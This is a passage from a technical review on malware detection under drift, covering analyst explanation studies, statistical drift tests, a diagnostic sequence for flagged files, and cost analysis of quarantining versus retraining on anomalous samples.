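The analysts gave the right verdict in 60 of 72 decisions, or 83%, but an analyst who called every alarm false would have scored 67%. Fewer than four in ten of the right verdicts came with a correct explanation. The paper's summary gives 22 correct explanations, while the counts for the six cases add up to 23. The right answer for one case, the Windows connectivity check, is uncertain. The researchers list it as a false alarm, but in a footnote they call it a true alarm and say that the machine should never have produced that traffic.

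An analyst's reasons matter more for an anomalous explanation than for an ordinary alarm, because the right response depends on the cause. An analyst who correctly judges an unfamiliar program harmless but mistakes a parsing error for drift will recommend retraining on bad data.

Neither experience nor confidence predicted good explanations. The three best performers compared several log fields, checked them against the centre's database of devices and their owners, and looked for related events. Many participants complained that information was missing when it was available in the logs or the database. Moosmann and colleagues suspect that participants struggled to find and organise it under time pressure. A sample of twelve people at one centre is too small to show how common the problem is, but the best performers' habits are the most direct evidence here for how to investigate an anomaly.

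Other recent work tests the explanations that tools give to analysts. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) says that few studies examine how trust signals affect analysts' decisions. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) describes an experiment in which 12 analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each of four explanation styles. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of intrusion alerts for drones, recorded each operator's decision before and after the explanation appeared. This design can reveal operators who give up a correct judgement to follow wrong advice, which interviews cannot measure.

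The categories that researchers offered determined what participants could say about causes.

| Study | Participants | Task | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alahmadi and colleagues | 20 surveyed, 21 interviewed | Describe alarms and how they check them | Open discussion, centred on true and false alarms |
| Mink and colleagues | 18 interviewed | Give opinions on tools and explanations | Open discussion |
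| Moosmann and colleagues | 12 analysts | Judge six real cases | True or false alarm, with a written reason |
| *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* | 12 analysts, 12 students | Judge 16 simulated alerts | Real threat, benign anomaly or false positive |

Participants did not have to distinguish drift from manipulation in any of these four studies. A new malware family and a disguised SMS stealer would both count as true alarms or real threats, so an analyst could get a perfect score without noticing the difference.

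### One record for each file

Alharbi and Syed propose a framework that would show an investigator several of these pieces of evidence. It covers Windows programs and uses features extracted in advance, without running any file. Each file in a weekly batch gets a record with four main parts.

The priority is a calibrated probability that the file is malicious. Calibration adjusts raw scores so that, for example, about 80% of the files with a priority of 0.8 turn out to be malicious. This holds only while the mix of files stays the same. If half the calibration data were malware but an investigator's stream had one malicious file for every 55 benign ones, a priority of 0.8 would correspond to a probability of only about 7%. The ranking of files would stay the same, but the priority could no longer be read as a probability. Alharbi and Syed plan to test how performance changes at about that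 ratio.

The record also lists the features with the largest attributions. A consistency score then compares them with documented malware behaviours. Two people independently map features to entries in two public catalogues of techniques, MITRE ATT&CK and the Malware Behavior Catalog. The framework collects the techniques that a file's top features point to and compares them with a reference set for the same file, which a separate analysis tool has produced. The score is the Dice coefficient:

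C = 2|T_map ∩ T_ref| / (|T_map| + |T_ref|)

T_map is the set of techniques the attributions point to, and T_ref is the reference set. Suppose T_map contains keylogging, code injection and encrypted communication, while T_ref contains keylogging, code injection, screen capture and starting automatically with Windows. The sets share two techniques, so C = 2 × 2 / (3 + 4) ≈ 0.57.

A high score means the explanation is plausible, but Alharbi and Syed warn that it doesn't show the verdict is correct. A low score may come from gaps in the mapping or the reference set. Files get no score if their top features have no behavioural meaning or their reference set is empty. Malware that hides its contents could easily be among these files, so the score may be missing where an analyst most needs help.

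The record also has a drift flag, based on the same kind of rejection that Transcend uses. The flag does not depend on the attributions or change the priority. If an Android version of the framework processed the ambiguous three-feature file, it might flag the file for review but still rank it low, because the detector classifies it as benign. An investigator who examined only the top of the queue would then miss the file.

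Alharbi and Syed's protocol has no results yet. They say that an adaptive adversary might manipulate detectors or explanations, but their evaluation does not cover this. They will ask experts to rate the framework's output only if they get ethical approval. Success on their main measures would show that the framework ranks files well and detects declining accuracy, but not that investigators can use it to diagnose causes correctly.

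### Weekly tests on attributions

Alharbi and Syed name three tests for the weekly comparison with a fixed reference window. These tests can run on attributions as well as on features and scores.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one quantity at a time. For every value t, it compares the share of reference files at or below t with the same share for this week's files, and takes the largest gap. Suppose the payment library gives any file that contains it an attribution of −3.0, and all other files have an attribution of 0. If 5% of reference files and 30% of this week's files contain the library, the largest gap is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25.

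The population stability index sorts values into bins and adds up the changes:

PSI = Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

pᵢ is the share of reference files in bin i, and qᵢ is this week's share. With one bin for files that contain the library and one for the rest, the index is 0.25 × ln 6 + (−0.25) × ln(0.70/0.95) ≈ 0.52. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.25 is a large shift.

Maximum mean discrepancy compares whole vectors, using a function k that measures how similar two files are:

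MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

The reference files are x and x′, and this week's files are y and y′. If the two groups come from the same source, files are as similar across groups as within them, and the result is zero.

This test can detect new combinations of features. Suppose that 10% of reference files read SMS messages and load code at run time, another 10% contain the payment library, and no file is in both groups. This week, 5% have all three features, 5% have only the first two and 5% have only the library. Each feature is still present in 10% of files, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap and the stability index are zero for every feature. Maximum mean discrepancy, with a suitable k, can detect the new group with all three features. Those files could be banking apps, repackaged malware or disguised SMS stealers.

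For a linear detector with fixed weights, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on one feature's attributions gives the same result as a test on its values, because each attribution is the value times a constant. Attributions can add information when a model combines features in more complicated ways. Using them also makes maximum mean discrepancy less sensitive to shifts in features with tiny weights, since those shifts barely change the attribution vector. This makes alarms more relevant to the detector, but the test could miss a change that the detector ignores and an analyst would care about.

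Large batches make these tests very sensitive. With 45,000 files in each group, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap of about 0.01 is significant at the 5% level. A team that tested all 2,568 features of EMBER2024 separately at that level could expect up to about 128 alarms in a week when nothing had changed. Alharbi and Syed will fix their alarm thresholds before testing, but the paper doesn't give the values.

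Their paper also cites a study in which altering inputs changed the attributions even when the detector's verdict stayed the same. A weekly test might therefore detect manipulation before accuracy falls. But the study compared clean and altered versions of the same inputs, so it doesn't show whether the effect would be distinguishable from ordinary change between weeks.

### A sequence for diagnosing an anomaly

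The analyst studies and field reports support a five-step sequence. Nobody in these studies tried the whole sequence, and interviews can't show how often it would reach the right cause. Quick checks come before slow ones, and the decision about training data comes last.

1. **Rule out a pipeline fault.** The analyst extracts the features of some stored files again and compares them with the saved vectors. If the vectors differ, extraction has changed. If only the attributions differ, the cause lies in the model, the background data or the explanation software. Matching results make a recent change in extraction unlikely, but they don't exclude wrong labels or a fault that was there from the start. The analyst should also ask the people who run the affected systems about recent changes, because the surge of ICMP traffic shows that such changes may never reach the security team.

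2. **Check provenance and signing.** A known developer's usual signature and release channel support new benign software and make repackaging unlikely. They are not proof, since criminals can steal signing keys. A missing or unknown signature supports no particular cause, because small honest developers also lack a track record. Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees relied on similar context, such as who owned a machine and what the customer's business was.

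3. **See whether the anomaly is isolated or part of a cluster.** Moosmann and colleagues' best performers looked for related events, and one of Mink and colleagues' participants suggested limiting comparisons to the last 90 to 120 days. Many files with one signature from a known company suggest a software release. Shared malicious code suggests a family. A run of nearly identical files with falling detection counts supports evasion, while a single odd file leaves every cause open.

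4. **Observe what the file does when run in isolation.** Malicious behaviour excludes benign software, while harmless behaviour excludes little. To separate a new family from evasion, the analyst has to check whether the component that lowered the score has any function.

5. **Decide whether the sample may enter retraining.** This decision limits the damage if an earlier step gave the wrong answer. He and colleagues warn that retraining depends heavily on accurate labels, which are often unrealistic to expect. A sample with a doubtful label should therefore wait. Bursztein's limit on how much training data one source may supply, and his side-by-side test of new models, also apply here.

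The diagnosis ends at the first step if a confirmed fault or change of tool accounts for the whole anomaly. An intrusion can coincide with a software update, so the analyst should check that the model's explanations return to normal once the fault is fixed.

### One flagged file

Suppose the detector classifies the ambiguous app from the three-feature example as benign, but the system withholds the verdict because the app's credibility is only 0.08.

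The analyst first re-extracts the features of 50 stored apps and gets the same vectors. The apps' attributions under the current model are also the same, and the team that maintains the extraction software reports no recent changes, so a pipeline fault now looks unlikely.

The app displays a bank's name, but a customer downloaded it from an unofficial site and its signature doesn't match the bank's. The bank confirms that it didn't release the file. This rules out a new app from the bank and leaves repackaged malware, a disguised SMS stealer, and an unofficial but harmless copy. If the signature and release channel had matched, new benign software would have been the leading explanation, and the analyst could have confirmed it with a short test run.

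A search of the past 90 days finds nine more apps with the same code for reading SMS messages. The four oldest have no payment library, and the detector scored them +2.5. The later ones all have it. On a public scanning service, the number of scanners that flag each version falls from 30 to 4 over three weeks. This pattern is evidence of evasion, although the apps' authors could instead have begun repackaging genuine apps that already contained the library.

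When the analyst runs the file in isolation, it forwards passcodes to an unknown server, so it is malicious. It never shows a payment screen, and the analyst finds no code that calls the library, which a repackaged banking app would need for payments. Disguise is now the best explanation. The falling detection counts suggest that the malware's authors were responding to public scanners, and nothing indicates that they ever tested a file against this detector.

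The analyst labels the file as malware and allows it into the training data together with its earlier versions. The team includes only three of the ten near-copies, because all ten could give one group of criminals too much influence over the model. Retraining will probably weaken the payment library's effect on the score, which could cause false alarms on real banking apps that read passcodes, so the team tests the new model on a stored set of such apps before using it.

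The analyst also records "suspected evasion" in a separate field, with the evidence for it, because later researchers could not tell from the label "malware" alone that the authors had disguised the file.

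## The cost of treating every anomaly as an attack, and of treating none as one

An analyst who suspects one app can re-extract its features, ask the bank about it and run it in isolation. A team with thousands of flagged files can't do that for each one, so it needs a policy for files nobody has investigated. It could quarantine them all, stopping them from running and keeping them out of the training data, or it could accept them all. The less harmful policy depends on how many of the files attackers have manipulated and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

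### How often an accusation would be right

In a hypothetical example, a drift detector flags 10,000 files, of which attackers manipulated 20, a base rate of 0.2%. A test for manipulation catches 90% of the manipulated files and misclassifies 5% of the rest as manipulated.

| | Test accuses | Test does not accuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Not manipulated | 499 | 9,481 | 9,980 |
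| Total | 517 | 9,483 | 10,000 |

Only 18 of the 517 accusations, about 3.5%, are right. An accused file is about 17 times as likely to be manipulated as an average flagged file, but there are so many innocent files that the 5% falsely accused far outnumber the 18 real cases. Even if the test caught all 20 manipulated files, only 3.9% of its accusations would be right. For half of them to be right, the test could falsely accuse only 18 of the 9,980 innocent files, or about 0.18%. Even a 5% false-accusation rate may be optimistic, since the noise test by Yudin and colleagues would flag roughly half of unfamiliar Gmail sessions at one of its best thresholds.

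The base rate matters just as much. If attackers had manipulated 1,000 of the 10,000 files, the same test would correctly flag 900 files as manipulated and wrongly flag 450. Only the phishing study by Apruzzese and colleagues comes close to measuring this rate, so most teams would have to estimate their own.

Indirect evidence suggests that most anomalous files are innocent. In *SEED*, Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues (2026) tried sending analysts the files farthest from known examples, and most were benign. They attribute this to drift in benign software combined with the small share of malware in the data. A benign file can't be evading a malware detector, although an attacker might plant one to poison the training data.

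Running a second test with the same error rates on just the 517 accused files would raise the share of correct accusations from 3.5% to about 39%, if the two tests' errors were independent. They probably wouldn't be if both tests used the same feature vector, so checking each file's provenance would be a better second test.

### When quarantine costs less than acceptance

Let p be the probability that a file is manipulated, A the cost of a false accusation and M the cost of a miss. Quarantining the file costs A if it is innocent, so the expected cost is (1 − p)A. Accepting it costs M if it is manipulated, so the expected cost is pM. Quarantine is cheaper when pM > (1 − p)A, which rearranges to

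p > A / (A + M)

The probability p that a flagged file is manipulated is about 3.5%, so quarantining it is worthwhile only if a miss is at least about 28 times as harmful as a false alarm (499/18). Only 2 of the 9,483 files that the test does not flag are manipulated, so quarantining those as well is worthwhile only if a miss is at least about 4,740 times as harmful.

| Cost of a miss, in false accusations | Cheapest policy |
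|---|---|
| Below about 28 | Accept every flagged file |
| About 28 to 4,740 | Quarantine only the accused files |
| Above about 4,740 | Quarantine every flagged file |

Without the test, the team would have to choose between the first and last policies, and the break-even point would be a ratio of 499.

The rule treats every false accusation as equally harmful, although wrongly accusing a banking app is different from wrongly accusing a new malware family. The new family should be blocked even if nobody designed it to fool a detector, so the accusation does harm only by keeping the family out of the training data. The rule also adds up harm file by file, although losing one sample of a new family hardly affects a model, while losing all of them can leave it unable to recognise the family.

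### Analyst time and blocked software

Amalapuram and colleagues cite an estimate that one analyst can review about 80 samples a day. *DRMD* gives the same figure for an average company, so analyst capacity is uncertain. At 80 a day, one analyst would need six and a half days for the 517 accused files and 125 working days for all 10,000. In an eight-hour day, that leaves six minutes per file, which is too little for the checks that distinguish a new family from evasion.

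Labelling only the most anomalous files can also leave a team with a much worse detector than labelling the files a detector is least certain about. *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Chen, Ding and Wagner, 2023) simulates a team that labels a fixed number of apps each month and retrains on them. The first model learned from apps dated 2012, and the test covered July 2013 to December 2018. When the team labelled the 50 apps a month about which a linear detector was least certain, the detector missed 17% of malware and raised false alarms on 0.6% of benign apps. When it labelled the 50 apps that CADE ranked as most unusual, the detector missed 36% of malware and raised false alarms on 13% of benign apps.

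Published evaluations usually count false alarms on legitimate software without estimating the harm they cause. Suppose, in the illustration, that half of the innocent flagged files are legitimate programs and the rest are new malware. Quarantining the accused files would block about 250 legitimate programs, and quarantining every flagged file would block 4,990. The harm from blocking one program, A, depends on the customer. A game that fails to install may lead to one complaint, while a bank's blocked app update affects everyone who needs it that day. An operator could estimate A from its own support records, but another company's figure might be far off.

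### Models that age without new files

A team that keeps every unfamiliar file out of training also stops its model from adapting to change. Chen and colleagues found that the F1 score of a classifier trained on a year of Android apps fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. A classifier they trained only once missed an average of 38% of malware over their seven-year collection.

Even a few labels reduced the damage. The table shows the percentage of malware missed at different monthly labelling budgets. The linear detector learned from the apps it was least certain about. Chen and colleagues' method learns a measure of similarity between apps and selects for labelling those that fit poorly with their nearest neighbours. The newer collection starts with apps from 2019, and its test runs from July 2020 to December 2021.

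| Labels per month | 2012–2018 apps, linear detector | 2012–2018 apps, similarity method | 2019–2021 apps, linear detector | 2019–2021 apps, similarity method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 48.8 | 27.7 |
| 100 | 15.4 | 13.7 | 43.1 | 27.4 |
| 200 | 14.1 | 9.4 | 40.3 | 27.7 |
| 400 | 12.9 | 7.8 | 34.7 | 21.5 |

At 80 files a day, an analyst needs two and a half days to label 200 files a month. The first 50 labels bring most of the benefit on the older apps, but even with 400, the linear detector misses a third of the newer malware. These figures probably overstate how well all the methods work. Chen and colleagues simulated the analyst with VirusTotal verdicts that had years to settle, and the newer collection includes only malware that more than 15 scanners detect, which excludes most malware that successfully evades detection.

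Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that models perform worse over time, but at different rates. The Android model that Haque and colleagues tested lost more than a third of its F1 by 2016–2017. The Windows classifier built by Joyce and colleagues hardly declined in twelve weeks, except on new malware families. In *Trident*, the F1 of a decision-tree classifier for Windows files fell by about 0.065 in a year. These studies differ in file type, malware share and labelling rules, so they don't establish that Android models decline faster.

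An ageing model needs new labelled files, but not necessarily new features. In *Is It Overkill?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues followed Android apps from 2015 to 2021. A model trained only on the first three months decayed, while retraining every month on the latest three months kept F1 high. The retrained model did just as well with the original 20,000 features as with a list updated every month, although only about 2,100 of the original features still occurred in apps by the end of 2021. Choosing features well could not make up for withholding new files from training.

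None of these experiments tested withholding only the anomalous files and retraining on the rest. The closest evidence is from Fan and colleagues, who limited one update to easily detected malware and found that the model then did worse on later apps than with no update. Quarantining every anomaly would similarly leave a training set of familiar files, so it could do more harm than not retraining.

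### Whether behavioural detectors age more slowly

Withholding files does less harm if the detector stays accurate for longer without new data, as *Trident* is designed to do. A language model wrote rules for detecting suspicious behaviour from reports of what 4,307 malware samples did when run in isolation. Trident's designers kept 8,648 rules, none of which raised a false alarm on benign files from the same month. The system takes a majority vote among these rules, the language model's own verdict on a file's report, and a decision tree that examines the file without running it.

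The rules and the tree came from files dated September 2019 or earlier, and the test covered the following twelve months. The system's F1 was 0.975 at the start and end of the test, while the tree's alone fell from 0.975 to 0.91. The table gives averages over the whole test.

| Detector | Malware caught | False alarms on benign files |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, never retrained | 93.6% | 0.10% |
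| Decision tree, retrained monthly with 1% new labels | 95.8% | 0.08% |
| Neurlux, a neural network that reads behaviour reports | 92.5% | 0.97% |
| Rules, with the language model deciding unclear cases | 93.6% | 0.24% |
| All three votes combined | 96.4% | 0.03% |

Behavioural data alone do not explain the result, because Neurlux and two simpler classifiers learned from the same reports and still lost accuracy in the second half of the year, while the rules held steady. The designers suggest that a language model's general knowledge keeps it from relying on coincidental patterns in the data. In one collection studied by other researchers, for example, the word "Spotify" occurred only in malware, so an ordinary classifier would learn to treat it as a sign of malware.

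The test files are older than the language model's training data, so the model may have already learned about some of them. To check, the designers wrote new rules from malware first seen in 2026 and tested them on 589 other samples from the same collection. The rules caught 93.9%, compared with 94.2% on the older files. This is good evidence against memorisation, but it doesn't show how well the rules hold up over time, because the training and test samples came from the same period. The designers also had no new benign files, so they couldn't measure false alarms on current software.

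The rules mostly missed malware whose reports contained little activity. Some of these samples crashed, and others may have recognised the test environment and done nothing harmful. An attacker could therefore still evade the behavioural part, which is one reason the system keeps the decision tree. Running a file can take five minutes or more. Microsoft reported blocking 4.5 million new malware files a day in 2025, so a large vendor would probably have to reserve this method for files that faster checks can't classify.

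If the result holds for current files, a team with such a detector could keep doubtful files out of training for months with little harm. The rule's value of A would then fall, and quarantine would be worthwhile at a lower probability of manipulation.

### What accepting every file costs

Accepting every anomaly avoids these problems but lets in manipulated files. The backdoored Android models that Yudin and colleagues tested gave the attacker's chosen verdict in most attempts, yet they were so accurate on ordinary apps that a routine check would have missed the backdoor. The attacker had altered only 2% of the benign training samples. Nelson and colleagues made a spam filter useless by controlling 1% of its training messages.

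Those percentages are shares of a training set. Even if all 20 manipulated files in the illustration were poison, they would make up at most 0.2% of the new data. The experiments don't show damage at that level, but they don't show that it is harmless either. The more likely harm from accepting a few files is that malware runs on someone's device and the model learns some wrong labels. M rises steeply if the files belong to a campaign, because a miss then affects every later file with the same pattern.

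Wrong labels can also build up without an attacker. The Android detector DroidEvolver trained on its own verdicts to avoid manual labelling, and Chen, Ding and Wagner cite a later finding that it quickly poisoned itself. Amalapuram and colleagues found that storing wrongly labelled samples significantly degraded their detector, because its training method repeatedly trains on stored samples.

Self-labelling is attractive because it can save analysts a lot of work. In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026), analysts label a few informative files, the model retrains on them, and the retrained model then labels only the files about which it is very confident. On Android and Windows data, this method cut manual labelling by up to 90%, with detection comparable to retraining on full labels.

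The order of these steps limits early mistakes, but wrong automatic labels can still spread errors. The disguised SMS stealer in the three-feature example scores −0.5, close enough to the boundary that an analyst would probably review it. If a similar file scored −3.5, the model could confidently label it benign and train on it without anyone checking.

Updates can do harm even when every file is genuine and correctly labelled. *Regression aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* measured "security regression", in which an updated model misses malware that the previous version caught. This affected up to 3–6% of malware after updates, and a change to the training method roughly halved the problem. Bursztein recommends testing models on a fixed collection of known attacks, which would reveal the loss.

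### Blocking and training as separate decisions

Quarantine both blocks a file from running and withholds it from training. Mistakes in these two decisions do different amounts of harm, so a team can apply the rule to each one separately. Suppose that letting a manipulated file run is 10 times as harmful as blocking an honest one, while training on a manipulated file is 100 times as harmful as losing an honest training sample. The threshold for blocking is then 1/11, or about 9%, and the threshold for withholding from training is 1/101, or about 1%. If an accused file had a 3.5% probability of manipulation, the team would let it run but leave it out of the next update.

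The team should block a file that behaves maliciously when run in isolation, whatever its author intended. It can train on the file once an analyst has confirmed the label.

The drift flag that Alharbi and Syed propose is milder because it leads only to a review. But an analyst still has to do the review, and a backlog would in effect quarantine whatever was flagged without anyone having decided to.

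Withholding suspected files from training works best when they are spread across many families. If most belong to one new family, withholding them all would repeat the problem Chow and colleagues found with Dnotua, whose absence from training caused a large loss of accuracy. An analyst could instead label a few files from each cluster and add those to the training data, which would keep the family represented while limiting any one source's influence.

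### Waiting for better labels

A team can also postpone the training decision. Antivirus verdicts on a new file are often wrong at first, and an early "benign" label is the most dangerous kind for training. *MALET & Katalina* (2026), a dataset of macOS malware, includes files with zero detections that researchers later linked to malicious behaviour. The project therefore does not treat an undetected file as benign by default. It marks such files as benign with high confidence only when there is evidence of trust and provenance, and excludes those with revoked certificates or known links to abuse.

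Joyce and colleagues waited at least 90 days after a file first appeared on VirusTotal before using its scan results as labels. Their classifiers' performance hardly declined over twelve weeks, so a delay of that length might do little harm to a Windows detector's performance on familiar malware. It would do more harm on new families, where the same classifiers were weaker. For Android, the fall to 0.76 in six months suggests that a long delay would do considerable harm unless analysts labelled some new files immediately.

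Amalapuram and colleagues wait one, three or eleven months before adding new samples to the store of reusable training examples. They chose these intervals because earlier research found that VirusTotal labels can take weeks to several months to settle. The model still trains on the analyst's labels in the current update, but the delay applies to the samples it will train on repeatedly, for which a wrong label does the most damage.

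Waiting won't help with files that no scanner ever learns to recognise, and these may have become more common. Haque and colleagues found that the number of detected Android samples fell sharply from 2022 onwards, and that most of the remaining detections came from only a few scanners. They suggest that malware may have become better at evasion or that the scanners may have changed their criteria.

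### Checking a random sample

To apply the cost rule, a team needs the base rate of manipulation among its flagged files, which it can estimate by investigating a random sample of them. Choosing files because they look suspicious would make the estimate too high. The estimate will be imprecise if manipulation is rare. At a true rate of 0.2%, a sample of 500 files, which takes about six analyst-days to investigate, contains one manipulated file on average and none 37% of the time.

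Finding no cases of manipulation in 500 would still be useful, because it would mean the base rate is probably below 3/500, or 0.6%, by a standard statistical rule for 95% confidence. At 0.6%, only about one in ten of the accusations made by the test in the illustration would be correct, so quarantining the accused files would be worthwhile only if a miss did at least nine times as much harm as a false accusation.

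Labels from a random sample can also go into training. In the *Trident* comparison, adding a random 1% of each month's files to the training data, fewer than 70 files in an average month, raised the decision tree's detection from 93.6% to 95.8%. The paper cites an earlier study of Windows malware as finding that random selection works about as well as more complex methods. Chen, Ding and Wagner say the same study showed that uncertainty sampling performs very well, so a team that selects files at random may lose some accuracy.

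The estimate depends on how well the analysts judge cause. If they wrongly called 1% of honest files manipulated, a sample of 500 would produce about five false cases and the one real case, making the estimated base rate six times too high. Errors of this size are plausible, given how often the analysts whom Moosmann and colleagues tested reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. A second analyst could remove most of the false cases by reviewing only the few reported ones, provided the two analysts didn't tend to make the same mistakes.
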